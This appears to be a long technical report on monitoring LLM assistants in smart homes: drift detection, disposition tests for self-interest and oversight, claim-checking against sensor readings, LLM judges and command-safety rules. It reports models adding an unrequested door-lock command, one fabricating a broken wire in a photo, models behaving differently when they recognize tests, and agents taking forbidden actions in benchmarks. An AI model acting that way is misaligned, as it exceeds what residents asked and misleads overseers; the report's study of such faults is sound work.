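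- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and automated tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they removed instructions line by line and ran a wider set of evaluations. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

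A customer who sent fixed test prompts straight to Anthropic's API would not have detected these changes, because they didn't affect the API. A device maker has a similar layer of its own code between the model and the home, so its fixed prompts should pass through the hub software as well as the provider's API. The tests should also include a conversation that resumes after a long silence, because a home assistant is idle every night.

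### Changes in disposition

A new version of a model may handle ordinary requests as well as the old one but be more willing to do something harmful. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, allowing itself to be stopped, and declining access it doesn't need. Kaplan aimed to measure changes in these tendencies with a stated margin of error.

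The test for self-interest has 30 questions, each phrased six ways, and the test for accepting human oversight has another 30. A separate set contains 35 harmful requests. An LLM judge sorts each answer into categories, one of which counts as aligned. A version for home devices might include six phrasings of a question about whether the assistant would stop adjusting the bedroom heating when told to.

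To separate change from noise, Kaplan first had every model answer every question twice, so any difference between the two rounds had to be chance. On self-interest, the rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. In comparisons between models, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge does.

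The smallest change that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions, that was about 3 points for a model that almost always gave the aligned answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Paraphrases don't count as extra questions, because answers to different wordings of the same question are correlated.

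Kaplan then trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to create changes of known strength. The table shows how much the share of aligned answers on self-interest changed for one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
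| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the harmless copy with reasoning on, but gave aligned answers far less often with reasoning off. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change. A company may well shorten or switch off reasoning to make connected lights respond faster, so it should test the model both with the setting its customers get and with reasoning off.

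An overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the overall score moved by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan did not test providers' updates, so it isn't known how often real updates shift a model's disposition. The questions also look like test questions, so a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could give misleading answers. The judge's errors mostly cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but only if the judge stays the same. A company that rents its judge should therefore save the answers and have one version of the judge grade both sets.

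### Models stored on devices

If the model runs on the hub, the company can check the model file using its hash, a short string calculated from every byte of the file. Changing a single byte almost certainly produces a different hash. The hub calculates the hash when it starts and sends it to the company, which compares it with the hash of the file it released. This catches a damaged download or a failed update. It doesn't cover the model's instructions or the program that runs it, which need separate version checks. An attacker who controls the hub could also make it send the expected hash.

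A digital signature adds proof of who published a file, but developers usually sign the full-precision weights. Devices instead run a compressed (quantized) copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is often made by someone else. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models in GGUF, a common format for running models locally. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to reproduce them byte for byte. One reason is that GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings, which affect rounding and therefore the stored weights.

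For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details and recreated seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors, and five of eight on Arm processors. A single compiler setting made the results identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A device maker that compresses its own model should use that setting for every build and keep the released file. Otherwise, two legitimate builds of the same model may have different hashes, and an engineer could mistake the difference for tampering.

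Compression can change a model's behavior without changing its accuracy. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 75% before and after compression. On 100 commands, as many as 25 right answers could have become wrong while 25 wrong ones became right. A company should therefore compare the two versions' answers to each command, because improvements for other users don't help a household whose usual phrase has stopped working.

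The device seems to matter less than the compression. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tested models that sort text into categories. Moving them to a different device changed no labels in 128 comparisons for each of two model families, while 8-bit compression on the same graphics processor changed one in 192. The model had been close to undecided on the labels that changed, which is the kind of near tie that B3IT looks for. These rates are probably too low for generated text, because an LLM writes many tokens in a row and one changed token can alter everything after it.

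A fleet will rarely run just one version. *Compact LLM Deployment and World Model Assisted Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing* (2026) describes turning one cloud model into a family of smaller ones, each fitted to particular hardware. If the example fleet has three generations of hub, two model releases and two sets of instructions in use at once, it has up to 12 combinations, and hubs that were offline during an update will add more. If a new release raises the share of commands that residents reverse from 5% to 10% but has reached only a tenth of homes, the fleet's average rises to just 5.5%. The company needs a separate baseline for each combination, so every trace should also include the model's hash and the version of the program that runs it.

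### Deciding whether a change matters

The tests that detect the smallest changes in a model are the least informative about harm. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of further training, but a model's response to the letter "x" doesn't show whether it will keep a bedroom warm. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new server software. At one endpoint in the live study, the words changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attributed this to a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text.

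Measuring the model's internal activity doesn't solve this problem. Kaplan also measured the models' activity along a direction associated with seeking power. Training on correct medical advice alone caused a shift in this measure about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful advice, but it didn't make the model's answers on self-interest any less aligned.

The cheap tests can also miss harmful changes. If a provider shortens answers at busy times, the first token might be unchanged while the resident no longer hears the warning at the end.

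The cheap tests therefore work best as a trigger for the larger ones. The company can check the first token every hour and, when it changes, immediately run the 1,050 household prompts and the disposition questions, comparing each answer with the saved one. It should also run them every night, in case the hourly check misses a change. If the new answers are acceptable, the company needs to record new baseline samples, or the hourly check will keep raising the same alarm. Even a perfect score applies only to the readings written into the prompts, so a model that correctly reports the test's 17.2 °C could still misreport the temperature in a real living room.

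## Checking statements against the device readings

To find out whether a model describes real homes correctly, the company has to compare the model's statements with what the devices recorded.

### One alert, claim by claim

At 19:30 the assistant in the home with the cold living room sends a message: "The living room was at 17 degrees when the heating came on at 6:40 p.m., and it had reached 21 by 7:20. It was cold because a window was open. The back door is locked."

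A program splits the message into claims that each state one fact. For each claim it finds the device, converts the number to the unit in the trace, and looks up the reading nearest the stated time. It then marks the claim as supported, contradicted or uncheckable.

| Claim | Record | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The room was at 17 degrees at 6:40 | 17.2 °C at 18:39:50 | Supported |
| The heating came on at 6:40 | On at 18:40:06 | Supported |
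| The room had reached 21 by 7:20 | 20.1 °C at 19:20 | Contradicted |
| A window was open | No window sensor | Uncheckable |
| The back door is locked | "Locked" at 14:05, nothing since | Uncheckable |

Someone has to choose the rules behind these marks. If the program allows half a degree for rounding, 17 passes and 21 fails. The program also has to convert units. If the message had given the first temperature as 63 °F, a program that compared only the numbers would have marked it contradicted, although 63 °F is 17.2 °C. A claim about the present needs a recent reading, and the lock reported "locked" more than five hours earlier. A claim that something didn't happen is even harder to check. For example, "Nobody rang this afternoon" is supported only if the doorbell was online all afternoon.

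Uncheckable claims should be counted separately. Suppose the program marks 600 of 1,000 claims supported, 30 contradicted and 370 uncheckable. The contradicted claims are 3% of all claims but 4.8% of those the program could check. If a new version of the model generates more claims about causes and people's intentions, which the program can't check, the first figure will fall even if the model is no more accurate.

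Checking claims also can't reveal what the message left out. If the smoke alarm sounded at 19:10 and the message didn't mention it, all five marks would stay the same. The program therefore also needs a list of events that a message must mention, and has to check the text for each one.

Simple text patterns can split alerts that follow a standard form into separate claims. Doing the same for free conversation probably requires a second language model. That model can drop a claim or change its meaning, so people should compare a sample of the extracted claims with the original messages.

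### Giving the model named values

A model's statements are easier to check if it works from a short list of named values instead of a long run of readings. Sofat and Sodhi (2026), in *Beyond Thresholds*, tested this design on simulated refrigerated shipments, mostly of milk. Ordinary software turns the temperature history into four values: remaining shelf life in hours, the current rate of spoilage, the uncertainty of the shelf-life estimate, and the risk that the milk spoils before delivery. An LLM, Microsoft's Phi-4, receives these values with details of the route and returns an explanation and a ranked list of actions. The LLM can't change the four values, so a checker could compare a statement such as "about 48 hours left" directly with the shelf-life field.

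Which false statements a checker can detect depends on the values it uses. Milk kept at 6.5 °C never sets off an alarm set at 8 °C, but its shelf life is about 96 hours, compared with 160 at 4 °C. A checker using only the temperature limit could not detect that "the milk is in perfect condition" is false.

The uncertainty value could also set the tolerance. The software calculates this value by estimating shelf life 500 times with different assumed bacterial counts and sensor errors, then dividing the standard deviation of the estimates by their average. If the average is 48 hours and the uncertainty is 0.1, the standard deviation is about five hours. The check would then accept "about two days" and reject "70 hours".

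An explanation can match the device readings and still get the reasoning wrong. Five experts rated 200 explanations on whether they identified the right event, described how it shortened shelf life, and recommended a suitable action. They judged 83% correct on all three counts. The figure was 62% when the model didn't have the reference documents that the system normally retrieves for it. The most common mistake, in 12% of explanations, was to blame one event when several had contributed.

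The system nevertheless chose the best action in 99.5% of runs, so a good decision is weak evidence for the explanation that comes with it. (It is also weak evidence for using an LLM to decide. An ordinary optimization program chose the best action every time, and simply keeping to the planned route was best in 90.9% of runs.)

### Why camera descriptions are harder

No device in the home keeps a list of what a camera's images show, but other devices can confirm a few facts. A door sensor shows whether the door opened, and a doorbell logs each press. *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026) reports that descriptions from Google's cameras can now include sounds such as sirens and breaking glass. If a description includes an alarm, a connected smoke alarm could confirm that it sounded. But no household sensor can show whether a man on the porch was holding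 a package.

An error in a clip's description can also affect other features. Google lets residents search their footage by asking questions in ordinary language, and sends a daily summary called Home Brief. If the description names the wrong object, a search for the right one may not find the clip.

*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) defines two kinds of invented content in video descriptions. An object hallucination is a noun for an object that is not in the video, and an action hallucination is a verb for an action that does not occur in it. To apply these definitions, somebody has to watch the video and identify its objects and actions.

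*Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) provides 1,167 pairs of videos and descriptions, with the words that the video doesn't support marked. A model trained on such examples was much better at finding these words than models without that training. Marking individual words brings the checking of camera descriptions closer to the claim-by-claim check above, because a reviewer can see which words may be unsupported.

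### Tests of camera descriptions

A reviewer at 9to5Google used Gemini with his own Nest cameras for about two weeks. One description read "Ben loads a bicycle into the car". The object was a disc golf cart, and he wasn't loading it, so the sentence contained both kinds of hallucination. Another described his wife taking out the trash as a package delivery. He found the same mistakes, stated with the same confidence, in the daily summaries. He also relayed a more serious case from The Verge, in which Gemini described a homeowner's shotgun as a "garden tool".

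Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* reports the complaints of one Australian user. Raccoons don't live wild in Australia, and the user had set the location correctly. Checking descriptions against a list of local animals would catch the raccoon errors, but not a kangaroo described as a person.

Somebody happened to notice these mistakes, so they don't establish an error rate. *Google vs. Ring vs. Arlo*, a more favorable review from Tom's Guide, compared cameras from six brands and found Gemini's descriptions "pretty accurate and helpful", but it doesn't give an error rate either.

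In a more systematic test, *SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,203 home-camera videos from YouTube, each described by people. The researchers read the models' output for 100 videos and sorted the failures into types, including misread events, missed events and invented content. GPT-4 then applied these types to the whole set by comparing the models' descriptions with the human ones. The models made more mistakes in describing events than in explaining whether they were abnormal. When asked only whether a video showed something abnormal, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed about three-quarters of the abnormal videos. Newer models should do better, and videos posted on YouTube are far more dramatic than ordinary home-camera footage.

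*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. Six current models described 196 short clips. Trained reviewers watched each clip and corrected every important error, first in a one-paragraph overview and then in a timeline describing the clip a few seconds at a time. On the clips with results for all six models, reviewers accepted between 54% and 73% of each model's overviews without changes.

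One clip showed a person cleaning a tiled wall, with a cloth in one hand and a bottle in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the two hands for two people and described the pair squeezing and twisting the cloth together, which did not happen in the clip.

Reviewers found more errors in the timelines than in the overviews, as the table shows.

| Error | Overviews with the error | Timelines with the error |
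|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 23.3% | 33.9% |
| Important omission | 11.5% | 17.9% |
| Camera movement mistaken for an event | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Unsupported guess about intent, identity or cause | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Wrong order or timing | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The gap is partly due to the timelines being longer and having to describe the camera's movement. Even so, 35% of the overviews that reviewers accepted came with a timeline that had at least one rejected part. A company that has people check only its daily summaries will probably miss many errors they would find by reviewing the clips.

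The clips were mostly stock footage, uploads of unrecorded origin and first-person household videos, not recordings from fixed security cameras, so the rates may not apply to porch cameras. Only one person reviewed each description independently, and a second person checked that review, so nobody knows how often two independent reviewers would have disagreed.

Comparing a description's wording with an approved description doesn't work as a substitute for human reviewers. Khedia and colleagues tried BLEU-4, a common measure of how many short phrases two texts share. It scored 0.51 at separating accepted overviews from rejected ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. There are many correct ways to describe ten seconds of video, and a wrong description can share nearly all its words with a right one.

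Asking the model to point to its evidence can also lead it to produce false evidence. *‘I don't understand how this happens’* (Collins, 2026) reports a case from a chat service in which Gemini was asked to mark the fault in a photo of a broken dryer and edited the photo to add a broken wire. A reviewer should look at the original image from the trace, not a copy the model has marked up.

### Comparing two knowledge graphs

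Another approach uses knowledge graphs to compare whole collections of statements over time. A knowledge graph stores facts as linked triples, such as (living-room thermostat, target, 21 °C). In *Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge Graph Structures*, Gupta, Haque and colleagues (2025) build two graphs from the same news articles. An LLM produces one, and fixed rules produce the other using dictionaries of names, text patterns, and a schema that lists the permitted classes (kinds of thing) and properties (kinds of relation).

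A program then measures the structure of each graph with three metrics: the share of classes in use, the share of properties in use, and how evenly the items are spread through the hierarchy of classes. The anomaly score adds up the differences:

A = sum over metrics of w × |M(model) − M(rules)|

M is a metric's value and w is its weight. The alarm goes off when A exceeds the average of past scores by a chosen number of standard deviations.

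Gupta and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, on three snapshots of news. In the third snapshot, the reference graph used 96% of the properties in the schema, while the models' graphs used between 9% and 40%. A separate hallucination score measures the share of items in a model's graph that fail a check against the source text or the schema. This score ranges from 0.28 to 0.95 in the results table, but the text reports 2% to 8% for most models. Because the table and text differ so much, and the scores came from a simplified version of the method, they are weak evidence of how often the models invented things.

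Three snapshots are also too few to test an alarm. With only three scores, none can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations above their average, so an alarm set at two standard deviations would never go off if the average includes the newest score. The snapshots also have different source labels, which makes it hard to tell a change in a model from a change in the news.

The structural metrics are too coarse for a home. If a model swaps the temperatures of the living room and the bedroom, its graph still uses the same classes and properties, so A doesn't change. Comparing the triples themselves would catch the swap.

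Gupta and colleagues' more useful idea is a way to work with a reference that is sometimes wrong. They treat the two graphs as "noisy sensors" and look for lasting changes in how much the graphs differ. Suppose that for every 100 facts about a home, the rules miss ten and the model adds five false ones, so the graphs differ on 15. If the model starts to add eight, the graphs differ on 18. The increase is visible even though the rules still miss ten.

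This works only while the reference's errors stay constant. If the company starts selling a new thermostat and nobody adds its name to the dictionary, the gap grows even though the model describes the thermostat correctly. If the rules and the model make the same mistake, there is no gap. Gupta and colleagues plan to have people audit samples from both graphs, which would help with both problems.

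### LLM judges and their errors

Many companies use an LLM judge to check statements that rules can't, such as most camera descriptions. The judge compares the statement with the image or the readings in the trace and reports whether they match. This is much cheaper than having a person check, but the judge can flag correct statements and pass wrong ones.

Some AI judges are barely better than chance. Khedia and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro watch the clips and list the important defects in descriptions by five of the models, including its own. Its defect counts scored 0.56 at separating overviews people had rejected from those they had accepted, while the length of the overview alone scored 0.52. A company that relied on this judge would learn very little, although the comparison puts it at a slight disadvantage because its counts also included defects in the timeline.

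A company can correct for a judge's mistakes if it knows how often they happen. Sensitivity is the share of wrong statements that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct statements that it passes. The flagged statements are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

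true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 4% of outputs, the true error rate is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 400, of which about 205 are wrong and 195 are correct. It also misses about 51 wrong outputs.

When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity is 97%, the same 4% flagged rate means only 1.3% of outputs are wrong, and if it is 96%, none are. A company that estimates specificity from 500 correct outputs has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate could be from about 1% to 4%. With 5,000 correct outputs, the range narrows to between 2% and 3%. The formula is also unreliable when the judge is close to guessing, because the denominator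 approaches zero.

### Measuring the judge again after a shift

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a judge performs on one kind of data. Suppose a company measured a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% in summer, and images are now darker on winter evenings. The table shows two things that could happen if the company keeps using the summer values.

| Period | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Calculated true rate |
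|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 2.6% | 80% | 98% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Winter, more false alarms | 2.6% | 80% | 96% | 6% | 5.1% |
| Winter, more missed errors | 5.3% | 40% | 98% | 4% | 2.6% |

In the second row, the error rate appears to have doubled, but the model is as accurate as before. The third row is more dangerous because the error rate has doubled but the judge now misses a larger share of the errors, so the flagged rate stays the same and no alarm based on it would go off. This combination is plausible because a judge and a model with similar training may well do poorly on the same images.

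The judge's output alone can't distinguish these cases, so people have to label a new sample after every substantial shift in the data. Labeling the flagged outputs is quick because there are few of them and about half are wrong. Finding the errors the judge missed takes much longer. Under the summer figures, a person who reads 1,000 outputs that the judge passed will find only about five wrong ones, too few for a good estimate of sensitivity.

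Engineers can plant errors, for example by changing 17.2 to 21.7 in a message, and count how many the judge catches. This takes little work, but planted errors are probably easier to spot than real ones, so the test is likely to overstate the share of errors the judge catches. The labels should also cover each group of homes where the judge's accuracy might differ. For example, a judge that mistakes wallabies for people could be accurate in Ohio but make many errors in Queensland, where wallabies are common.

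### Repeated answers and other signs of uncertainty

A company can also ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Gupta and colleagues mention one such measure, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

H = −sum over groups of p ln p

Suppose a model describes one clip five times, with the randomness setting above zero. If all five descriptions mention a cat, H is 0. If three mention a cat and two mention a raccoon, H is 0.67, and the company might send the resident "an animal" instead of naming which one. Sampling all 20 million daily outputs in the example fleet five times would add 80 million calls a day, so this makes sense only for statements with serious consequences.

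Some repeated samples are already available because devices describe the same object in more than one clip. The 9to5Google reviewer's car was described as blue in some clips and gray in others, and his leaf blower was described as a rake halfway through the job. A program could compare descriptions of the same object across clips and flag disagreements.

Different models can also serve as a check on one another. Zhao and colleagues combined the votes of three models on whether each home video showed something abnormal:

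| Votes | Videos | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 781 | 91.2% |
| Two against one | 422 | 64.0% |

Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign that a label may be wrong. But about 69 of the 221 wrong labels came from videos on which all three models agreed. A company that had people review only the videos on which the models disagreed would check 35% of the videos and still miss almost a third of the errors. Agreement is even weaker evidence when one model produces all the answers, because a model that consistently labels a kangaroo as a person will give the same wrong answer if it is run five times.

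### When the reading itself is wrong

If the living-room thermometer reads 2 °C too high, the trace contains the same wrong number as the assistant's message, so the program marks the claim as supported, and so does a judge that receives the trace. The knowledge graphs match, and five repeated answers are identical. All these checks rely on the same thermometer, so together they provide no more evidence of the room's temperature than any one of them.

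The same applies to values that software calculates from readings. Sofat and Sodhi model bacteria in milk with a growth rate proportional to e^(0.1T), where T is the temperature in °C. If a sensor consistently read 2 °C too low, the milk's shelf life would look about 22% longer than it is, and an explanation that repeated the inflated figure would still pass the check. The uncertainty value would give little warning, because it accounts for random sensor error but not for a constant offset.

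Random sensor error also makes shelf-life estimates less accurate. When Sofat and Sodhi raised the standard deviation of the sensor noise from 0.5 to 1.5 °C, the average error in estimated shelf life rose from 2.9 to 8.0 hours. The estimates can also be wrong when the sensors are working normally. For shipments delayed at a checkpoint, they were off by 36 hours on average because the learned part of the software overcorrected.

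"Supported" therefore means only that a statement agrees with a particular device's record. A second thermometer, or another test for sensor faults, can show whether that record is reliable. Each stored mark should include the device's name and the time of the reading it was based on. If a thermometer turns out to have been wrong since October, the company can then find and recheck every statement it marked as supported based on that thermometer.

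## Checking commands and their effects on devices

The hub needs to check each command as it arrives, because a command may unlock a door within a second, whereas a program can recheck a statement months later. The first checks need only the command, and the last one uses the device's response. The table shows how commands could fail each check in the home with the cold living room, where the right command is "set temperature, living room, 21". All the checks use fields from the trace.

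| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Is the command well formed? | "Set temperature, living room, cozy" |
| Is it permitted? | "Unlock front door", after a voice from the street |
| Does it match the request? | "Set temperature, bedroom, 21" |
| Is it safe in the present state? | "Set temperature, living room, 21", with the window wide open |
| Did the device carry it out? | The hub accepts 21, but the thermostat's target stays at 18 |

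### Form and permission

Ordinary software can check a command's form. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of smart-home assistants, runs on a simulated home that rejects a command if the device doesn't offer that operation or a value has the wrong type or is out of range. A range check would stop a target temperature of 210 °C, but it would let through 12 °C when the model should have chosen 21 °C.

Whether a command is permitted depends on who gave it and which device it affects. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave an LLM agent a limited set of tools and a temporary access token that a resident can revoke, and kept critical devices out of the trial. When they asked for information from a restricted part of Home Assistant, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had, but failed. Because data from devices can contain hostile instructions, the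 hub should enforce permissions in ordinary software instead of relying on the model to follow them.

### A door lock that nobody asked for

A command can be well formed and permitted but have nothing to do with the request. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, an assistant that splits a request into subtasks, turns each into device commands, and fills in values from the household's past preferences. When given the test request "If there's no one at home, save energy," IoTGPT produced the expected commands to turn off appliances, but also one to lock the door.

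The lock command was well formed, and it was permitted if the household lets the assistant lock doors. It also looks safe because most people want an empty home locked, though it could lock out someone who has stepped into the garden without a key. Only comparing the command with the request would catch the error, since locking a door saves no energy.

The hub could make that comparison using a list of device types for each purpose. The list for saving energy might include lights, appliances and heating, while the one for security might include locks, cameras and alarms. A lock command that follows a request to save energy would need the resident's approval.

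Yu and colleagues tested IoTGPT on 97 requests with four models, including GPT-4o (the oldest), GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Depending on the model, 8.25% to 21.65% of requests produced at least one command that wasn't in the answer key. The researchers considered many of these extra commands potentially useful, so the rate overstates how often IoTGPT did something a resident would object to. They counted extra, missing and malformed commands separately, which is worth copying because each fault needs a different repair.

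IoTGPT has two safeguards. It first tries commands on simulated copies of the home's devices and corrects any that cause errors, but the lock command would run there without an error. It then lets the resident review the result, a step the researchers turned off for this comparison. The resident would need to read carefully because this request creates a standing rule, and one hasty approval would lock the door every time the home is empty.

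### Rules about the state of the home

To decide whether a command is safe, the hub needs rules about which combinations of device states it must avoid. The first four rules below are adapted from two research projects, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, and Menezes, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *Knox*:

- The heater and the air conditioner are never on together.
- The window is closed whenever everyone is away.
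- At most two sprinklers run at once, because the water pressure is limited.
- If the outdoor camera is on, the porch light or the floodlight is on.
- The heater never runs for two hours with a window open.

The heater rule involves time, so ordinary "if" and "and" can't express it. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to logical statements:

□ ¬ □[0,120] (heater on ∧ window open)

Here □ means "always", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and □[0,120] means "throughout the next 120 minutes". The hub starts a timer when both conditions hold and resets it when either stops. If the heating comes on at 18:40 and someone opens the window at 19:00, the rule is broken at 21:00. Checking only the heating command would miss this, because the window was closed when the command arrived. The hub has to check the rule whenever a device changes state, and it has to act within the two hours to prevent a violation.

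The exact wording of the rule also matters. If a thermostat switches the heater off for ten minutes every half hour, the timer resets each time, so the heater could run on and off all night with the window open without breaking the rule. A limit on total heating time, such as two hours in any four-hour period, would catch this. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of AI agents in simulated environments, notes that rules with time limits also require accurate timing of events. A hub that misses the "window closed" message may keep counting for hours after the window is shut.

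Translating rules from words into logic can change their meaning. As worded, one of Li and colleagues' ten rules is that the heater should be off when the temperature is above a threshold and no one is home. Their formula turns it off when either condition is true. In an empty house at 3 °C, the formula would keep the heater off even though the worded rule allows heating, which might keep the pipes from freezing. Someone should test each formula on a few such cases before the hub enforces it.

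Commands that are safe on their own can also break a rule when combined. In an example from Menezes and colleagues, one routine turns on the outdoor camera and porch light at 8 p.m., another turns off the porch light at 1 a.m., and a third turns off the floodlight after ten minutes without motion. At 1 a.m. the camera may be left filming in the dark. Testing every combination by hand is impossible because 30 devices with four states each have more than 10¹⁸ combined states.

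Their program, Knox, checks all the routines against all the rules before any routine runs. When a device's state is unknown or routines disagree about it, Knox assumes the worst for each rule. It missed no violations, and fewer than 4% of the violations it reported were false. It checked 500 routines in about a quarter of a second. But Knox has no rules about time, and it assumes that devices never fail and that only commands change their state. Its guarantee doesn't cover a resident opening a window by hand, so the hub still needs to check rules while the devices are operating.

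Letting the hub repair violations automatically is also risky. Menezes and colleagues describe an earlier system, APEX, that handles each rule separately. If one rule requires the windows to be closed when the air conditioner is on, and another requires them to be open while someone cleans with bleach, APEX closes the windows to start the air conditioner and traps the fumes inside.

### Confirming what the device did

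After sending a command, the hub should read the device's state and compare it with the requested state. The right time to read it depends on the device. A lamp may take three seconds to brighten and a radiator 40 minutes to warm a room. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that this timing can change a test result considerably. GPT-4.1 sometimes made lights brighten over two or three seconds, although its instructions called for immediate changes, and the test read the lights without waiting. Allowing three seconds raised its success rate on indirect requests from 44% to 62%.

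A physical effect is stronger evidence than a device's report. The living room in the example warmed by 2.9 °C in 40 minutes. But a thermostat could correctly report a target of 21 °C while the room warmed by only 0.3 °C, perhaps because of a cold boiler or an open window.

SimuHome is a simulated home in which devices gradually change temperature, humidity, light and air quality. Seo and colleagues used it to test 18 models on 600 requests, half of them impossible to fulfill. For requests that should change the home, the simulator compares the home's final state with the goal. If a command is scheduled for later, the simulator fast-forwards before checking. The table shows success rates on possible requests for the strongest model, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, and for the older GPT-4.1. An LLM judge graded the responses in the first row.

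| Request | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 98% | 100% |
| Act on a remark such as "it feels sticky" | 44% | 80% |
| Carry out an explicit command | 84% | 86% |
| Act at a set time | 50% | 60% |
| Act when another device finishes | 46% | 72% |
| Make two devices finish together | 34% | 56% |

Each figure comes from 50 requests, so those near 50% have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Even so, scheduling was clearly the hardest task, partly because the scheduling tool confirms only that it has registered the plan. If a scheduled command later fails, the model receives no error. The model does receive errors for immediate commands, and more than 40% of the successes on explicit commands came after it had corrected a mistake.

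Asking GPT-4.1 to review its own schedule helped little. It recovered from at most 18.5% of its failures when one device had to wait for another to finish, and from none when two devices had to finish together. When the system immediately reported that the commands had failed, the model recovered from 55–67% of its failures. A hub that verifies scheduled commands when they run should therefore send the result to the model as well as to the company.

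SMH-Bench also checks that every device the request didn't mention stayed the same, which would catch a model that turns on the right fan but also switches off the freezer. It tests an automation's trigger separately from its action, because a model can set up the right action with the wrong trigger, such as a hall light that comes on whenever nobody is moving. The benchmark covers 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices, and it was used to test 13 models available by the first half of 2026. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 85.2% of tasks when it could query the home as it worked. Its success rate was 94% on simple commands but only 64% on automations, and no model exceeded 71% on automations in either of the benchmark's two settings. Models also did worse in larger homes.

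End-state checks miss faults that don't affect the final state. If the front door is already locked, an extra lock command from IoTGPT changes nothing, so it passes. If a model turns off the stove while someone is cooking and turns it back on a minute later, the final state is correct even though the cooking was interrupted. To catch these faults, the hub has to check the commands and the states in between.

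### Blocking a command or detecting it afterwards

The hub can block a suspicious command before it runs, or let it run and raise an alarm. The better choice depends on how much delay checking adds, the consequences of a mistaken block, and whether anyone can undo the command.

| | Blocking before execution | Detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Milliseconds for a fixed rule, or many seconds if the model must look through a camera | None for the resident, but a fault lasts until someone corrects it |
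| If the check is wrong | A valid request fails | A false alarm goes to the company |
| Best for | Unlocking a door, calling emergency services | Lights, small changes in heating |

Suppose a tenth of the example fleet's 20 million daily outputs are commands, and the hub wrongly blocks one in 1,000. It would then refuse 2,000 valid requests a day, or one per home every 50 days. That is tolerable for door locks but irritating for lamps. An alarm is of limited use after a mistake that nobody can undo. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks that stop a robot before it mixes hydrochloric acid with bleach, which releases chlorine gas.

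*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on unnecessary interventions, using a simulated house with a robot and networked devices. In its tasks, the same alert can have different causes. A smoke alarm may mean that a pan is about to ignite, a pan is already on fire, a resident is cooking, or the sensor is faulty. The monitor checks every step as well as the final state. In the cooking task, for example, the stove must stay on throughout and nobody may call emergency services.

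Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, attempted 20 tasks twice each and failed 122 of the 240 runs. In 42 of the failures the model did something forbidden, and in 16 it did not make a required intervention. Astra, the best model, passed 12 tasks in each round. Three models, including Astra, usually shut off the stove or water within a second of the alarm, and they sent 39 of 40 such commands before looking at any image.

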